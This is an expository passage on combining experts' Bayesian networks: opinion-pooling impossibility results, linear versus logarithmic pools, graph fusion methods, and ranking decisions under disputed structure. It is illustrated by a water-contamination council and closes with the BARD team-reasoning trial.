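Christian Genest and Carl Wagner had proved a similar theorem in 1987 and used it to argue against requiring a pool to preserve independence. Their version covered every independence, including contrived ones between events such as "A without B" and "C or D". Pennock and Wellman's covers only the variables in the graph, so a modeller cannot dismiss it as a problem with contrived events. They also showed that the impossibility remains even if the pool has to preserve only those independences that some expert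 expects to vanish once something else is known. For example, contamination and the virus become dependent when the clinic reports its visits. Independences that hold whatever else is known cause no such conflict.

### Averaging one table at a time

A modeller can keep the agreed graph by averaging the experts' probabilities within each conditional probability table and multiplying the results. The first theorem does not apply, because this method does not pool the joint distributions state by state. However, the combined distribution may depend on the direction of an arrow, even when reversing the arrow would leave every expert's distribution unchanged.

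In Pennock and Wellman's example, two experts both draw an arrow from A to B:

| | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(B given A) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| P(B given not A) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The averaged tables give A and B together a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300. Suppose both experts reverse the arrow without changing their beliefs. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities for B are 0.56 and 0.70, and their probabilities for A given B are 0.143 and 0.914. The averages are 0.63 and 0.529, which give A and B together a probability of 0.333. The linear pool of the experts' joint probabilities gives a third answer, (0.08 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.36. If a precaution were worth taking only when the probability of both events exceeded 0.32, the decision based on the averaged tables would depend on the direction of the arrow.

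A second theorem extends the problem beyond averages. If the pooled opinion must depend only on the experts' beliefs, and not on the order of the variables, then no formula that works table by table can satisfy both unanimity and the ban on dictators. When a variable A comes first in the order, its table is just P(A), so the formula must combine the experts' values of P(A). When A comes last, with every other variable as a parent, the same formula must combine their probabilities for A given everything else. The formula must therefore give the same answer whether the group pools before or after dropping variables, and whether it pools before or after learning facts. Given unanimity, only linear pools meet the first requirement and only logarithmic pools meet the second, so only a dictator meets both.

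### What the logarithmic pool preserves

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average of the experts' probabilities for each state, rescaled to add up to 1:

P₀(ω) ∝ P₁(ω)^α₁ × P₂(ω)^α₂ × … × Pₙ(ω)^αₙ

where ω is a state and the weights α add up to 1. For the two economists, with equal weights, it gives A a probability of 0.667, B 0.551 and both together 0.367. The last number is the product of the other two, so A and B stay independent.

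Its behaviour when evidence arrives is a practical advantage. Suppose two engineers both accept Graph A and the accuracy of the tests, but one puts the probability of contamination before testing at 0.1 and the other at 0.02. After two positive results, their probabilities are 0.69 and 0.29. The council's pooled figure, with equal weights, depends on the method:

| | Pool first, then use the tests | Use the tests, then pool |
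|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The threshold for a notice is 0.5. With a linear pool, the council should issue one if it averaged the engineers' opinions before the laboratory reported, but not if it averaged them afterwards. With a logarithmic pool, the timing makes no difference.

Pennock and Wellman also proved that the logarithmic pool preserves every Markov independence that the experts share. In a Markov independence, given some of the variables, one variable is independent of all the rest. Everyone who accepts Graph A holds that Test 1 is independent of the other four variables once we know whether the water is contaminated. Each expert's odds on a positive Test 1 then depend only on contamination. The pooled odds are the product of the experts' odds, each raised to the power of that expert's weight, so they also depend only on contamination.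 The two tests therefore remain separate pieces of evidence in the pooled opinion, however much the experts disagree about the probabilities.

The pool does not preserve colliders. The independence of contamination and the virus is not a Markov independence, because it does not involve the other variables and no longer holds once the clinic reports. Suppose two doctors agree that contamination has a probability of 0.1, that the virus has a probability of 0.2, and that the two are independent. They also agree about clinic visits, except when both causes are present. In that case, one doctor gives a rise in visits a probability of 0.8, while the other, who thinks the clinic would be too full to take more patients, gives it 0.2. The geometric averages for "rise" and "no rise" are then both √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. They add up to 0.8, so this combination of causes loses a fifth of its weight before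 rescaling. The pooled probability of contamination becomes 0.082 if the virus is in town and 0.1 if it is not, so the two causes are now dependent only because the doctors disagree about an effect. The overall pooled probability of contamination is 0.096, although both doctors said 0.1.

A Markov network, which has links without arrowheads, can represent the pooled opinion. Pennock and Wellman's procedure links the parents of each shared child, drops the arrowheads and combines all the experts' links. To recover a Bayesian network, it adds any links needed to break up long loops and then restores the arrowheads. If everybody starts with Graph A, the only addition is a link between contamination and the virus, and the network needs 13 numbers instead of 12. Larger graphs can grow exponentially during this procedure, even when the experts agree on the structure. According to *Graphical Models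 for Groups*, graphs are useful for pooling beliefs only under restrictive conditions.

Another drawback is that any expert with a positive weight can veto a state by giving it a probability of zero. The council's second expert holds that Test 2 always repeats Test 1. A logarithmic pool would therefore treat one positive and one negative result as impossible, even if the second expert's weight were only 0.01 and the first expert gave that outcome a probability of 0.306.

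Under the linear pool, no expert can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero, but the merged network would in general have an arrow between every pair of variables. Pennock and Wellman proved that computing even one entry of its probability tables is NP-hard, even when all the experts use the same graph. It is usually easier to keep the networks separate, put the same question to each and average the answers. For a conditional probability, this means averaging the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing.

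### Three ways around the theorems

Delegation avoids pooling across panels. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (2018) recommends taking probabilities only from the experts who know most about each part of the problem. Each panel is in effect a dictator over its own variables, which the theorems do not rule out. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) points out that the system can also recalculate the expected utilities after a panel revises its numbers, without anyone rebuilding the model. But the system ignores whatever the engineers know about rain, because rain is the meteorologists' subject. And if the engineers disagree among themselves about contamination, they still need to pool their probabilities.

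A second reply treats the experts' opinions as evidence for one person, the supra-Bayesian. She has her own prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(ω | opinions) ∝ P(opinions | ω) × P(ω)

She may reasonably break the unanimity condition. Suppose she and two advisers all start from even odds, and each adviser then sees separate evidence and arrives at a probability of 0.7. Each adviser's figure multiplies her odds by 7/3, so she ends up at 49 to 9, or 0.84, which is higher than either adviser's figure. If both advisers had seen the same evidence, her probability should be 0.7. The same question arose with the council's water samples, where the evidence came from tests instead of advisers.

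Of the three replies, this has the best foundation in probability theory, but it is the hardest to carry out. Pennock and Wellman note that the group must choose a real person or invent a fictitious person's prior beliefs. That person must then give the probability of every possible set of expert opinions in each state of the world, including how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. Experts who could not agree on a table for Test 2 are unlikely to find this task easier.

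The third reply is to fix the order of the variables by cause and effect. If A causes B, P(B given A) describes how B responds to A, and experts can sensibly average their estimates of it. P(A given B) also depends on how common A is, so experts should not average it. Fixing the order rules out the reversed calculation, so the answer in the example is 0.300.

This seems reasonable when the experts agree about causes, but two experts with the same beliefs about what will happen can now get different pooled results because they disagree about which variable is the cause. Passive records cannot settle that dispute when the experts' graphs are Markov equivalent. The timing problem also remains. The engineers' table for contamination keeps the same place in the order throughout, yet averaging it before the tests still gives 0.56, and averaging it afterwards gives 0.49.

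### Merging graphs that differ

So far the experts have shared a graph. When they do not, the usual approach is to merge the structures first and combine the probabilities afterwards. In the 1993 paper *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks*, Matzkevich and Abramson (2013) worked on the graphs because they considered the combination of probabilities relatively well understood. Pennock and Wellman's theorems cast doubt on that view six years later. *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (Peña, 2011) cites those theorems as the reason for settling the structure before the probabilities.

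The standard method has three steps:

1. Choose an order for the variables.
2. Rewrite each expert's graph so that every arrow points forward in that order, adding arrows where necessary so that the graph makes no new claims of independence.
3. Take the union: include every arrow that appears in any of the rewritten graphs.

The merged graph then encodes an independence only if all the experts accept it. Graph A and Graph B already fit the order R, C, T1, T2, F, V, so step 2 changes nothing and their union is Graph B. The facilitator's rule of including a disputed arrow also gives Graph B, and either way the dispute about the table for Test 2 remains.

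Rewriting matters when the arrows conflict. Suppose a third adviser thinks that an outbreak of illness overloads the sewage works, so he draws an arrow from clinic visits (V) to contamination (C) rather than from C to V. Combining his graph with Graph A as they stand would create a loop, so the analyst has to reverse one of the two arrows. Before reversing an arrow, she gives the node at each end the other node's parents. Reversing C → V in Graph A therefore adds arrows from rain to clinic visits and from the virus to contamination. Graph A and the adviser's graph need 12 numbers each, and their union needs 18 whichever arrow she reverses.

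The rewritten arrows no longer stand for causes. The arrow from the virus to reservoir contamination is there because the two are related once we know about clinic visits, not because the virus contaminates the reservoir. The council can still use the merged graph to find the probability of contamination for a decision about a notice, but should not use it to predict the effect of disinfecting the reservoir.

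The choice of order determines how many arrows the method adds. Matzkevich and Abramson showed that going through all possible orders would capture every independence the experts share. Six variables have 720 orders, which a computer can check easily, but twenty have more than two quintillion. They then looked at shortcuts, such as finding the fewest reversals that let two graphs fit together, or the fewest new arrows. These problems are NP-hard too, even if the analyst may change only one of the graphs. The proofs start from the problem of finding the fewest arrows whose removal would break every loop in a graph, which was already known to be hard. Adding the fewest arrows also does not always preserve the most independences. Matzkevich and Abramson give an example in which a reversal that adds two arrows appears to lose fewer independences than one that adds a single arrow.

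Peña defines a consensus graph as one that needs the fewest parameters among all graphs that imply only independences shared by every expert. He gives two graphs on four variables that have two consensus graphs, which are not even Markov equivalent, so the consensus can depend on an arbitrary choice. Finding a consensus graph is NP-hard for three or more input graphs, and he leaves the case of two open. He also proved that the three-step method gives the best possible graph for any fixed order of the variables, so all the difficulty is in choosing the order.

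He also found an error in the procedures that Matzkevich and Abramson had published for step 2. In his five-variable counterexample, both procedures link two variables that should stay independent. Whether this happens depends on which childless node the program picks first, which the original procedures did not specify. Changing one line fixes the error, and the corrected procedures run in time at most proportional to the cube of the number of variables.

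### Keeping the merged graph small

One expert's arrow is enough to put an arrow in the union, so merged graphs soon become too dense to use. *Structural Fusion of Bayesian Networks with Limited Treewidth using Genetic Algorithms* (Torrijos, Gámez and Puerta, 2024) merges three simple graphs on five variables. Exact calculation with any one of these graphs needs tables of at most two variables, but with their union it needs a table of all five.

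They cap the treewidth and look for the graph under the cap that is closest to the full union. To measure distance, they link the parents of each shared child, drop the arrowheads and count the links that appear in only one of the two graphs. A greedy method adds the most common arrows one by one as long as the cap allows. A genetic algorithm starts with many candidate graphs and, for 1,000 rounds, combines parts of the better ones and makes random changes. In tests with 10 to 50 variables and 10 to 30 input graphs, the genetic algorithm got closer to the union than the greedy method, in some cases five times as close.

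The union is a questionable target, though, because a single bad graph can spoil it. In *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (2025), Torrijos, Gámez and colleagues imagine 99 identical simple graphs and one dense graph full of false connections. The union reproduces the dense graph, and its average distance from the inputs is 5.94 links. Capping the treewidth reduces this to 3. They therefore aim instead to minimize the average distance from the input graphs, and they remove arrows from those graphs before merging them. The result matches the 99 simple graphs and has an average distance of 0.06.

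They tested this on seven published networks with 20 to 56 variables, from fields such as medicine and insurance. For each test, they made 10, 30 or 50 altered copies of a network by adding or deleting arrows at random. They then merged the copies, estimated the probability tables from 5,000 simulated records and compared the probability of each variable with its true value. These are the results for the methods tuned to the distance described above:

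| Network | Average error | Settings with a failed estimate (of 551) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies, not merged | 0.038 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithms | 0.041–0.042 | 4–7 |
| Greedy methods | 0.047–0.050 | 116–146 |
| Full union | 0.055 | 280 |

The capped methods are clearly better than the full union, which also took about 120 times as long to fit as the best capped method. But no capped method had a lower average error than the unmerged copies, so on this measure a group would have done about as well by picking one member's graph at random as by merging them all.

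A cap also has to be chosen, and a poor choice either removes real dependences or leaves the graph too dense. Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis*, use no cap. For each arrow in the union, their program counts how many links it would have to cut in each input graph to separate the arrow's two ends, after setting aside the variables that could explain the connection. It removes arrows with a low average count first. It continues until no arrows are left, then goes back to the stage at which the graph was closest to the inputs.

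In a small example with three graphs on four variables, the union keeps only one independence. Removing its weakest arrow restores two more useful ones, the only two that hold in at least two of the input graphs. One of these does not hold in the third graph, so the method has replaced the cautious rule that every expert must accept a claim of independence with something close to a majority vote.

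How well this works depends on where the input graphs come from. Torrijos and colleagues ran three kinds of test:

- **Altered copies of random graphs**, with 10 to 100 variables. Except in the smallest networks, the method recovered the original structure. The random changes were independent of one another, so most copies were right about any given arrow.
- **Altered copies of published networks**, with 8 to 724 variables. The merged graphs were close to the inputs but not to the original. In all but one network, a graph with no arrows at all was closer to the original than the merged graph was. They blame the random changes for destroying too much of the structure.
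- **Graphs that a program learned from separate sets of 5,000 records.** Here the merged graph was usually closer to the true one than the average input was. A diagnostic network called Pathfinder was the clear exception, and again did best with no arrows.

Human experts differ from all three kinds of input because their errors are neither random changes nor the result of separate samples. People with the same training may leave out the same arrow, and no vote among them would restore it. The tests measure how similar the graphs are, how well they fit data or how accurately they give the probabilities of single variables. None of the tests includes a decision, so a graph can do well on all of them and still lead to the wrong choice.

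The council's graphs show how much the two standards can differ. Graph A and Graph B differ by only one link, T1–T2, and give each variable the same marginal probability, but they lead to opposite actions after two positive tests. Deleting both arrows into clinic visits from Graph A would change three links but still lead to the right decision about the notice, because the clinic has not reported. Graphs A and B also tie on similarity, because each is at distance 0 from one expert's graph and 1 from the other's, for an average of 0.5. A third expert would break the tie, even if she knew nothing about how the technicians took the samples.

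## Ranking decisions while the structure is disputed

The council only has to rank its options, and it can sometimes do that without resolving the tie between the two graphs.

### When the dispute can stay open

An analyst can solve each expert's graph separately. If every expert prefers the same option, the group can choose it without settling the dispute over the arrow. After one positive test, both of the council's experts put the probability of contamination at 0.33. After two negative tests, they put it at 0.002 and 0.014. Neither would issue a notice in these cases. If one test is positive and the other negative, the first expert's probability is 0.059, and the second expert has to abandon his probability table, which ruled this outcome out. The arrow therefore affects the decision only after two positive tests.

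Even then, the disagreement matters only for some costs. With probabilities of 0.692 and 0.333, both experts would issue a notice if unprotected contamination cost more than 150, and neither would if it cost less than about 72. At the council's figure of 100, only one of them would. If the members decided that an outbreak would cost 160, both experts would issue a notice, and the council would not need to settle the dispute about the sample bottles first.

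In other fields, too, a different model structure has sometimes led to a different recommendation. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling* cites examples from models of breast cancer and of chickenpox vaccination.

### Averaging the expected utilities

If the experts rank the options differently but share the same utilities, the council can give each graph a weight and average. With weights w_A and w_B that add up to 1, the linear pool of the experts' probabilities gives an option d the expected utility

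EU(d) = w_A × EU_A(d) + w_B × EU_B(d)

This holds because an expected utility is a sum of utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Nobody has to build a merged graph, and an option that is best for every expert stays best however the experts are weighted.

The condition about utilities matters because averaging members' probabilities and costs separately can favor an action that every member opposes. Suppose one council member gives contamination a probability of 0.7 and a cost of 60, and another gives it a probability of 0.1 and a cost of 400. Their expected losses without a notice are 42 and 40, so both oppose a notice that costs 50. The averages are 0.4 and 230, which give an expected loss of 92, so the council would issue the notice.

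The council's members share their utilities. Suppose that before the tests they think it equally likely that the technicians took separate samples (Graph A) or tested one sample twice (Graph B). The two positive results then change the weights as well as the probability of contamination:

| | Graph A | Graph B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Probability of two positive tests | 0.117 | 0.27 | 0.1935 |
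| Weight after two positive tests | 0.302 | 0.698 | |
| P(C) after two positive tests | 0.692 | 0.333 | 0.442 |
| Expected utility of no notice | −69.2 | −33.3 | −44.2 |

Two positive results increase the weight on graph B because they are more than twice as likely if the laboratory tested the same sample twice. A notice scores −50, so the council should not issue one.

If the council had kept the weights at one half, the probability of contamination would have been 0.513 and it should have issued a notice. We can check which answer is better by counting days. In 1,000 days with separate samples, both tests are positive on 117, and the water is contaminated on 81 of those. In 1,000 days with a shared sample, both tests are positive on 270, and the water is contaminated on 90 of those. In total, both tests are positive on 387 days, and the water is contaminated on 171 of them, or 44%. Issuing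 notices on all 387 days would give a total utility of −19,350, while doing nothing on those days would give −17,100. Over all 2,000 days, issuing a notice whenever both tests are positive gives an average utility of −11.1 per day, and never issuing one gives −10.

One could still defend equal weights as fair to both experts. Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling may be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. On that view, 0.513 is a compromise between the two experts, and the council should not treat it as its own degree of belief about the water. The logarithmic pool, which never revises the weights, gives 0.515.

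In this case the averaged opinion is also a small Bayesian network. The experts disagree only about the table for Test 2, so averaging that one table is the same as averaging their whole distributions. The result is Graph B with less extreme numbers. After a positive first test, the second is positive with probability 0.95 in contaminated water and 0.6 in clean water. A facilitator who included the disputed arrow and averaged the experts' tables for Test 2 would therefore also get 0.442.

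### Where the weights come from

Each expert would give his or her own graph all the weight, so the weights have to come from somebody else or from records. They need not be exact. If Graph A is right, issuing a notice after two positive tests gains 0.117 × 19.2 = 2.25 on average compared with never issuing one. If Graph B is right, the same policy loses 0.27 × 16.7 = 4.5. The loss is twice the gain, so the council should issue a notice only if it gave Graph A a weight of more than two thirds before the tests. Members whose weights for Graph A range from 0.3 to 0.6 don't need to agree on a figure, because every weight in that range favours not issuing a notice.

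With more arrows in dispute, nobody can assign a weight to every graph by hand. Stefanini (2014), in *Chain Graph Models to Elicit the Structure of a Bayesian Network*, notes that six nodes allow 3,781,503 graphs. He instead asks experts about features, such as how many direct causes a variable has, and gives the same weight to all graphs with the same features.

Records can then revise the weights. In *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020), the structure is one more uncertain quantity, with probabilities that follow Bayes' rule:

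P(graph | records) ∝ P(records | graph) × P(graph)

Nobody knows the right tables, so P(records | graph) is an average over all the tables the graph could have. Suppose the laboratory has ten earlier pairs of results from water known to be clean, sampled in the same way as this week's. If every false-positive rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the records are seen, a particular sequence of n tests with k positives has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

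Suppose both tests were positive on two of the ten days and both negative on the other eight. Without an arrow between the tests, the results of Test 2 are one sequence with two positives in ten, which has probability 1/495. With an arrow, they split into two sequences, one with two positives out of two after a positive Test 1 and one with no positives out of eight after a negative Test 1. These have probability 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27. The records are 18 times as probable with the arrow as without it. If each test had been positive on two days, but never on the same day, the records would be only 1.5 times as probable without the arrow as with it. Ten pairs can thus provide strong evidence for the arrow but very little against it, because a graph with the arrow can also fit independent tests.

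The weights also have to belong to claims that exclude one another. According to the tutorial, graphs can overlap, so "Graph A fits" and "Graph B fits" can both be true. The council avoids this by attaching its weights to the facts behind the graphs, since the technicians took either one sample or two. Markov equivalent graphs should share one weight when the decision does not depend on causes, because they then represent the same claim. Suppose a third member redrew Graph A with the arrow from contamination to rain, and each of the three drawings got a third of the weight. Graph A's claim would then have two thirds, and the two options would tie at −50 without any new evidence.

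When records are few, many graphs fit them about equally well. Friedman and Koller (2013), in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure*, had in mind studies of thousands of genes with only a few hundred experiments. Picking the best graph is then arbitrary, so they calculate the probability of a single arrow by adding up the weights of all the graphs that contain it. A program can list every graph only for four or five nodes. But once the order of the nodes is fixed, each node's parents can be chosen separately, and the sum over graphs becomes a product of one short sum per node. Computing this product takes at most about nᵏ⁺¹ steps for n nodes with at most k parents each. Their program takes a random walk through possible orders. Different walks led to the same estimates, while walks through the graphs typically gave very different ones.

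The probability of an arrow is not enough to rank the options. The arrow between the council's tests has a probability of 0.70 after two positive results, but whether that is high enough to justify holding off on a notice depends on the costs.

Mäntyniemi, Haapasaari and colleagues (2013), in *Incorporating stakeholders' knowledge to stock assessment*, applied this kind of averaging to real disagreements about the herring stock in the central Baltic. They interviewed six stakeholders and turned each person's views into a probability model. They then merged the models, weighting each by how well stock data supported it. However, a model that fits past stocks well may still be poor at predicting the effect of a new catch limit.

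### Picking the most probable graph

Analysts often pick the most probable graph and treat it as certain. For the council, this leads to the same decision as averaging over the graphs, unless the weight on Graph A before the tests was between 0.667 and 0.698. In that range, Graph B is still more probable after two positive tests, but issuing a notice has the higher average expected utility because the possible loss without one is larger.

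The gap can be much wider in other decisions. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) describes an agency that finds a strong correlation between job training and employment. Training may help people find work, or people with good prospects may be more likely to seek training, in which case expanding the programme would achieve nothing. If the agency is 60% sure of the first explanation and acts on it alone, it will spend as though it were certain. Kaptein shows that averaging over the structures makes little difference if one structure is nearly certain, if both imply similar actions or if the loss hardly depends on the action.

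He also proves that averaging is optimal, but the proof assumes that the true structure is on the list and that the starting weights match how often each structure occurs. Given those assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the definition of expected loss. If the weights are badly off, picking one structure can do better.

In 6,400 simulated runs with two variables, averaging over the structures gave a loss 0.103 lower on average than picking one, and this advantage shrank as the samples grew. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Kaptein's score counts the cost of acting twice. It measures the distance from an optimum that already allows for that cost, then adds the cost again, so a smaller action can score better even when the direction of the arrow is known. The weights used for averaging were also rough, since each was the share of 100 resamples of the data that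 favoured a given direction.

In the simulations, Kaptein averages the actions themselves. That can work for a dose, but not for a notice, which a council either issues or doesn't. Even with doses, averaging can fail. If the contamination is in the north reservoir under one graph and in the south under another, putting half a dose of disinfectant in each might fail in both. Kaptein gives an abstract example of this kind of failure. Averaging the expected losses, as his own definition requires, avoids the problem because it compares only whole actions and would reject the half doses.

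### What it is worth to settle the dispute

After two positive tests, the council's expected utility is −44.2 if it decides at once. Suppose it could first learn how the technicians had sampled the water. If they took separate samples (probability 0.302), the council would issue a notice, with an expected utility of −50. If they tested one sample twice (probability 0.698), it would hold off, with an expected utility of −33.3. The weighted average is −38.4, so learning the sampling method before deciding is worth 5.8.

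All of this gain comes from the case where Graph A is right and knowing so reduces the council's loss from 69.2 to 50, which gives 0.302 × 19.2 = 5.8. A telephone call is clearly worth making, but an investigation is not if its cost and the harm from any delay total more than 5.8. If the council can only ask a technician whose memory is right 80% of the time, the answer is worth 2.3.

Before the tests, the answer is worth only 1.1, because there is a 19% chance that both tests will be positive and the council will need it. Without the answer, the best policy is never to issue a notice, so the tests are worth nothing. A council relying on a myopic analysis would therefore pay for neither.

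A third test on a fresh sample would help more than the call. If everyone agrees that this sample is separate, a positive result raises the probability of contamination to 0.91 in Graph A and 0.69 in Graph B, and a negative one lowers it to 0.22 and 0.06. Either way, the experts would agree on the decision. With the council's weights, the third test is worth 14.3 before its cost, more than twice as much as settling the dispute. The test is useful when nobody remembers how the earlier samples were taken.

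### Ranking without weights

Some analysts refuse to put weights on structures. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020), in *This Is What We Don't Know*, observe that pooling can hide disagreement. If one expert gives a pest a 5% chance of being present and another gives it 95%, the pooled figure only shows a value somewhere between. An assessor can average rival networks or keep them apart as "uncertainty scenarios", giving a separate answer for each without assigning them probabilities. Keeping them apart suits cases where nobody can list all the possibilities or where people do not want to assign probabilities to them.

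Records may also be a poor guide to how to weight the structures. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* explains that medical trials usually follow patients for a few years, while the models have to predict costs and benefits over a lifetime. Structures that are all plausible in the short term can give very different lifetime results. Analysts usually present the results under several structures without formally indicating how plausible each one is.

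That leaves the decision-makers to choose from a table like this one, for the council after two positive tests:

| | Graph A | Graph B | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | −50 | −50 | −50 | 16.7 |
| No notice | −69.2 | −33.3 | −69.2 | 19.2 |

The least controversial rule is dominance, which discards an option if another is at least as good under every graph and better under at least one. Here it discards neither option. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is the notice. An option's regret under a graph is how far its expected utility falls short of the best option's. The least-regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. This is also the notice, which has a regret of 16.7 if Graph B is right, compared with 19.2 for no notice if Graph A is right. Averaging with updated weights instead favored no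 notice.

People who favour averaging object that these rules ignore how plausible each graph is. Under the worst-case rule, the council would have to issue a notice whenever a single expert put the probability of contamination above 0.5, however weak that expert's reasons were. The least-regret rule is just as sensitive to the list of graphs. Suppose somebody suggests that the technicians mixed up the bottles with another town's, so the results are not from this reservoir. The probability of contamination would then still be 0.1, and a notice would have a regret of 40. Adding a graph for this mix-up to the table makes "no notice" the least-regret option, even if hardly anyone believes it happened. Leaving out the weights therefore makes the ranking depend more on which graphs are included.

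The decision that each rule favors can also change once the test results arrive. Before the tests, "issue a notice if both are positive" has an expected utility of −7.75 under Graph A and −14.5 under Graph B, while "never" has −10 under both. Both rules favor "never", because its worst case is −10 rather than −14.5 and its largest regret is 2.25 rather than 4.5. After two positive results, both rules favor issuing the notice. A council that used either rule would have to commit itself to its earlier plan or accept that it will abandon that plan if both tests are positive. Averaging with updated weights favors "no notice" both before the tests and after two positive results.

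One objection to averaging is that the weights of one half were invented, and the average is no more reliable than its weights. A member may only be willing to say that the weight on Graph A before the tests was between 0.5 and 0.8. The ranking changes at two thirds, which is inside that range, so averaging doesn't settle which decision is better. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine opinions, includes methods that keep such ranges instead of requiring people to choose one number.

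It seems sensible for the council to start with a range of weights and use another rule only if the range includes the point where the decision changes. Members who want to be more cautious about outbreaks should reflect that in the losses they assign, where others can question it. If they assign unprotected contamination a loss of 115 instead of 100, the averaged loss without a notice would be 50.8, and the council should issue one.

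### What no weighting can repair

All of these methods compare graphs that somebody has listed. Suppose the laboratory has the doubtful batch of chemicals from the earlier example, which would make two false positives more likely even with separate samples. Neither expert thought of the batch, so neither graph has a node for it. If the council telephones and learns that the technicians took separate samples, it will put all its weight on Graph A, calculate a probability of 0.69 and issue a notice. The correct probability is 0.47, which is too low to justify a notice, so the council will make the wrong decision even though the laboratory's answer was true.

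Large amounts of evidence can make this worse. Suppose both tests came back positive ten days in a row. If the days are independent, Graph B becomes over 4,000 times as probable as Graph A, and its weight rises from one half to more than 0.999. Yet under Graph B, such a run has a probability of about two in a million, and a faulty instrument would be a much better explanation. The weights only compare the listed graphs with each other, so somebody also has to check whether any of them fits the data well.

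Medical modellers face the same limit. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* averages a treatment's net benefit over several survival models, weighted by how well each predicts, but treats the models only as plausible approximations to the process that produced the data. Keeping some weight for "something else" is more honest, but nobody can calculate an expected utility for it. The council can still calculate that, even if "something else" made contamination certain, it would need a weight above 0.10 after the two positive tests to change the decision not to issue a notice.

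Omissions may be more common than open contradictions. *Causal Approach to Determining the Environmental Risks of Seabed Mining* reports 11 causal maps produced from interviews with experts. The maps had between 8 and 24 variables, but no two experts disagreed about the direction of an arrow. An expert who leaves out a variable may think it irrelevant or may never have considered it, and a facilitator should find out which before giving that expert's map any weight.

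Averaging also can't represent a feedback loop. The adviser who blamed the overloaded sewage works and the colleagues who drew the opposite arrow may both be right, in which case an outbreak causes further illness. Averaging their graphs treats the arrows as alternatives, so it misses the later rounds of illness that disinfecting the reservoir would prevent. Splitting the variables by week or month lets one graph include both arrows.

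No set of weights can correct a mistake that every expert shares, such as a wrong false-positive rate. Shared training can also distort the weights themselves. If four more experts with the same training as the first all drew Graph A, and all six experts were weighted equally, Graph A would have five sixths of the weight and the council should issue a notice. But if the four drew it only because they had learned the same rule about sampling from the same textbook, their graphs would add almost no evidence to the first expert's. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) cites the view that dependence between forecasters who share information sources or have a similar education is one of the biggest challenges in combining their judgments.

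Finally, people may argue about an arrow when they really disagree about values. A member who speaks for the town's restaurants might defend Graph B because he does not want a notice. The facilitator can ask him what he would recommend if the laboratory confirmed that it had used separate samples. If he would still oppose a notice, his disagreement is about the costs of 50 and 100, and more evidence about the bottles will not change his mind. Other members may want an option that is not on the list, such as delivering bottled water to schools. The group has to add that option before it can rank it, however it weights the graphs.

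Work on the herring fishery treated these questions separately. In *Involving stakeholders in building integrated fisheries models using Bayesian methods*, Haapasaari, Mäntyniemi and Kuikka averaged six stakeholders' assumptions about what affects the fish's growth, natural mortality and egg survival. They also used influence diagrams to study qualitatively how the stakeholders framed the management problem. In a related paper, *Baltic Herring Fisheries Management* (2012), they call for framing the problem from different perspectives as the first step in building a model. For the council, that would mean agreeing on the options and the costs before anyone argues for an arrow, so that members cannot yet tell which graph would give them the decision they want.

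## Experiments with people who build networks

The methods so far assume that advisers can turn what they know into a network, and that doing so will help them judge the evidence better. Neither is certain, since people may draw the wrong arrows, misuse the software or give up halfway. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for tests of these assumptions in a programme to improve analysts' reasoning. One of the four university teams it funded built BARD, a web program in which people with almost no training build a Bayesian network together and write a report from it.

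IARPA's trial of the four systems ended early because too many volunteers dropped out. BARD's developers had expected this and ran a smaller trial with paid participants. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this smaller trial.

### Teams with networks against individuals without

The trial randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. Each team had six to nine members, including a facilitator. After two hours of online training, the teams went through the usual steps, from choosing variables to filling in the tables, and then wrote a report. At each step, members had to publish their own attempt before they could see anyone else's. They could then revise it at any time, so this was a Delphi process without fixed rounds. The people working alone received a general guide to good reasoning,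 and later seminars taught them pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly.

Participants worked on three problems over five weeks. The first, about smoking and cancer, was partly for practice. The second, Kernel Error, required them to recognise explaining away. In the third, Cyberattack, they had to work out how much a second piece of evidence adds when the same thing may have misled both sources. The council faces the same question with its sample bottles. Markers gave a point for each correct answer and for each relevant observation in the justification, and half a point for an incomplete observation.

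| Problem | Points available | Teams' mean | Individuals' mean | Glass' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 (both parts) |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 9.8 | 2.8 | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 (both parts) |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 5.4 | 3.0 | |

Glass' Δ is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the control group, which here is the individuals. These are very large effects. IARPA had set a target of 0.25 for the first phase of its programme and 1.0 for the last, though it used a slightly different measure.

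Korb and colleagues expected the gap between teams and individuals to widen in the second part of each problem, which added variables and introduced the main difficulty. It did in Kernel Error but not in Cyberattack, where even the teams earned only a third of that part's points. Totals were low partly because people who reason correctly still leave out many of the observations that earn points. But with totals this low, a team could beat the individuals easily and still misjudge the dependent evidence.

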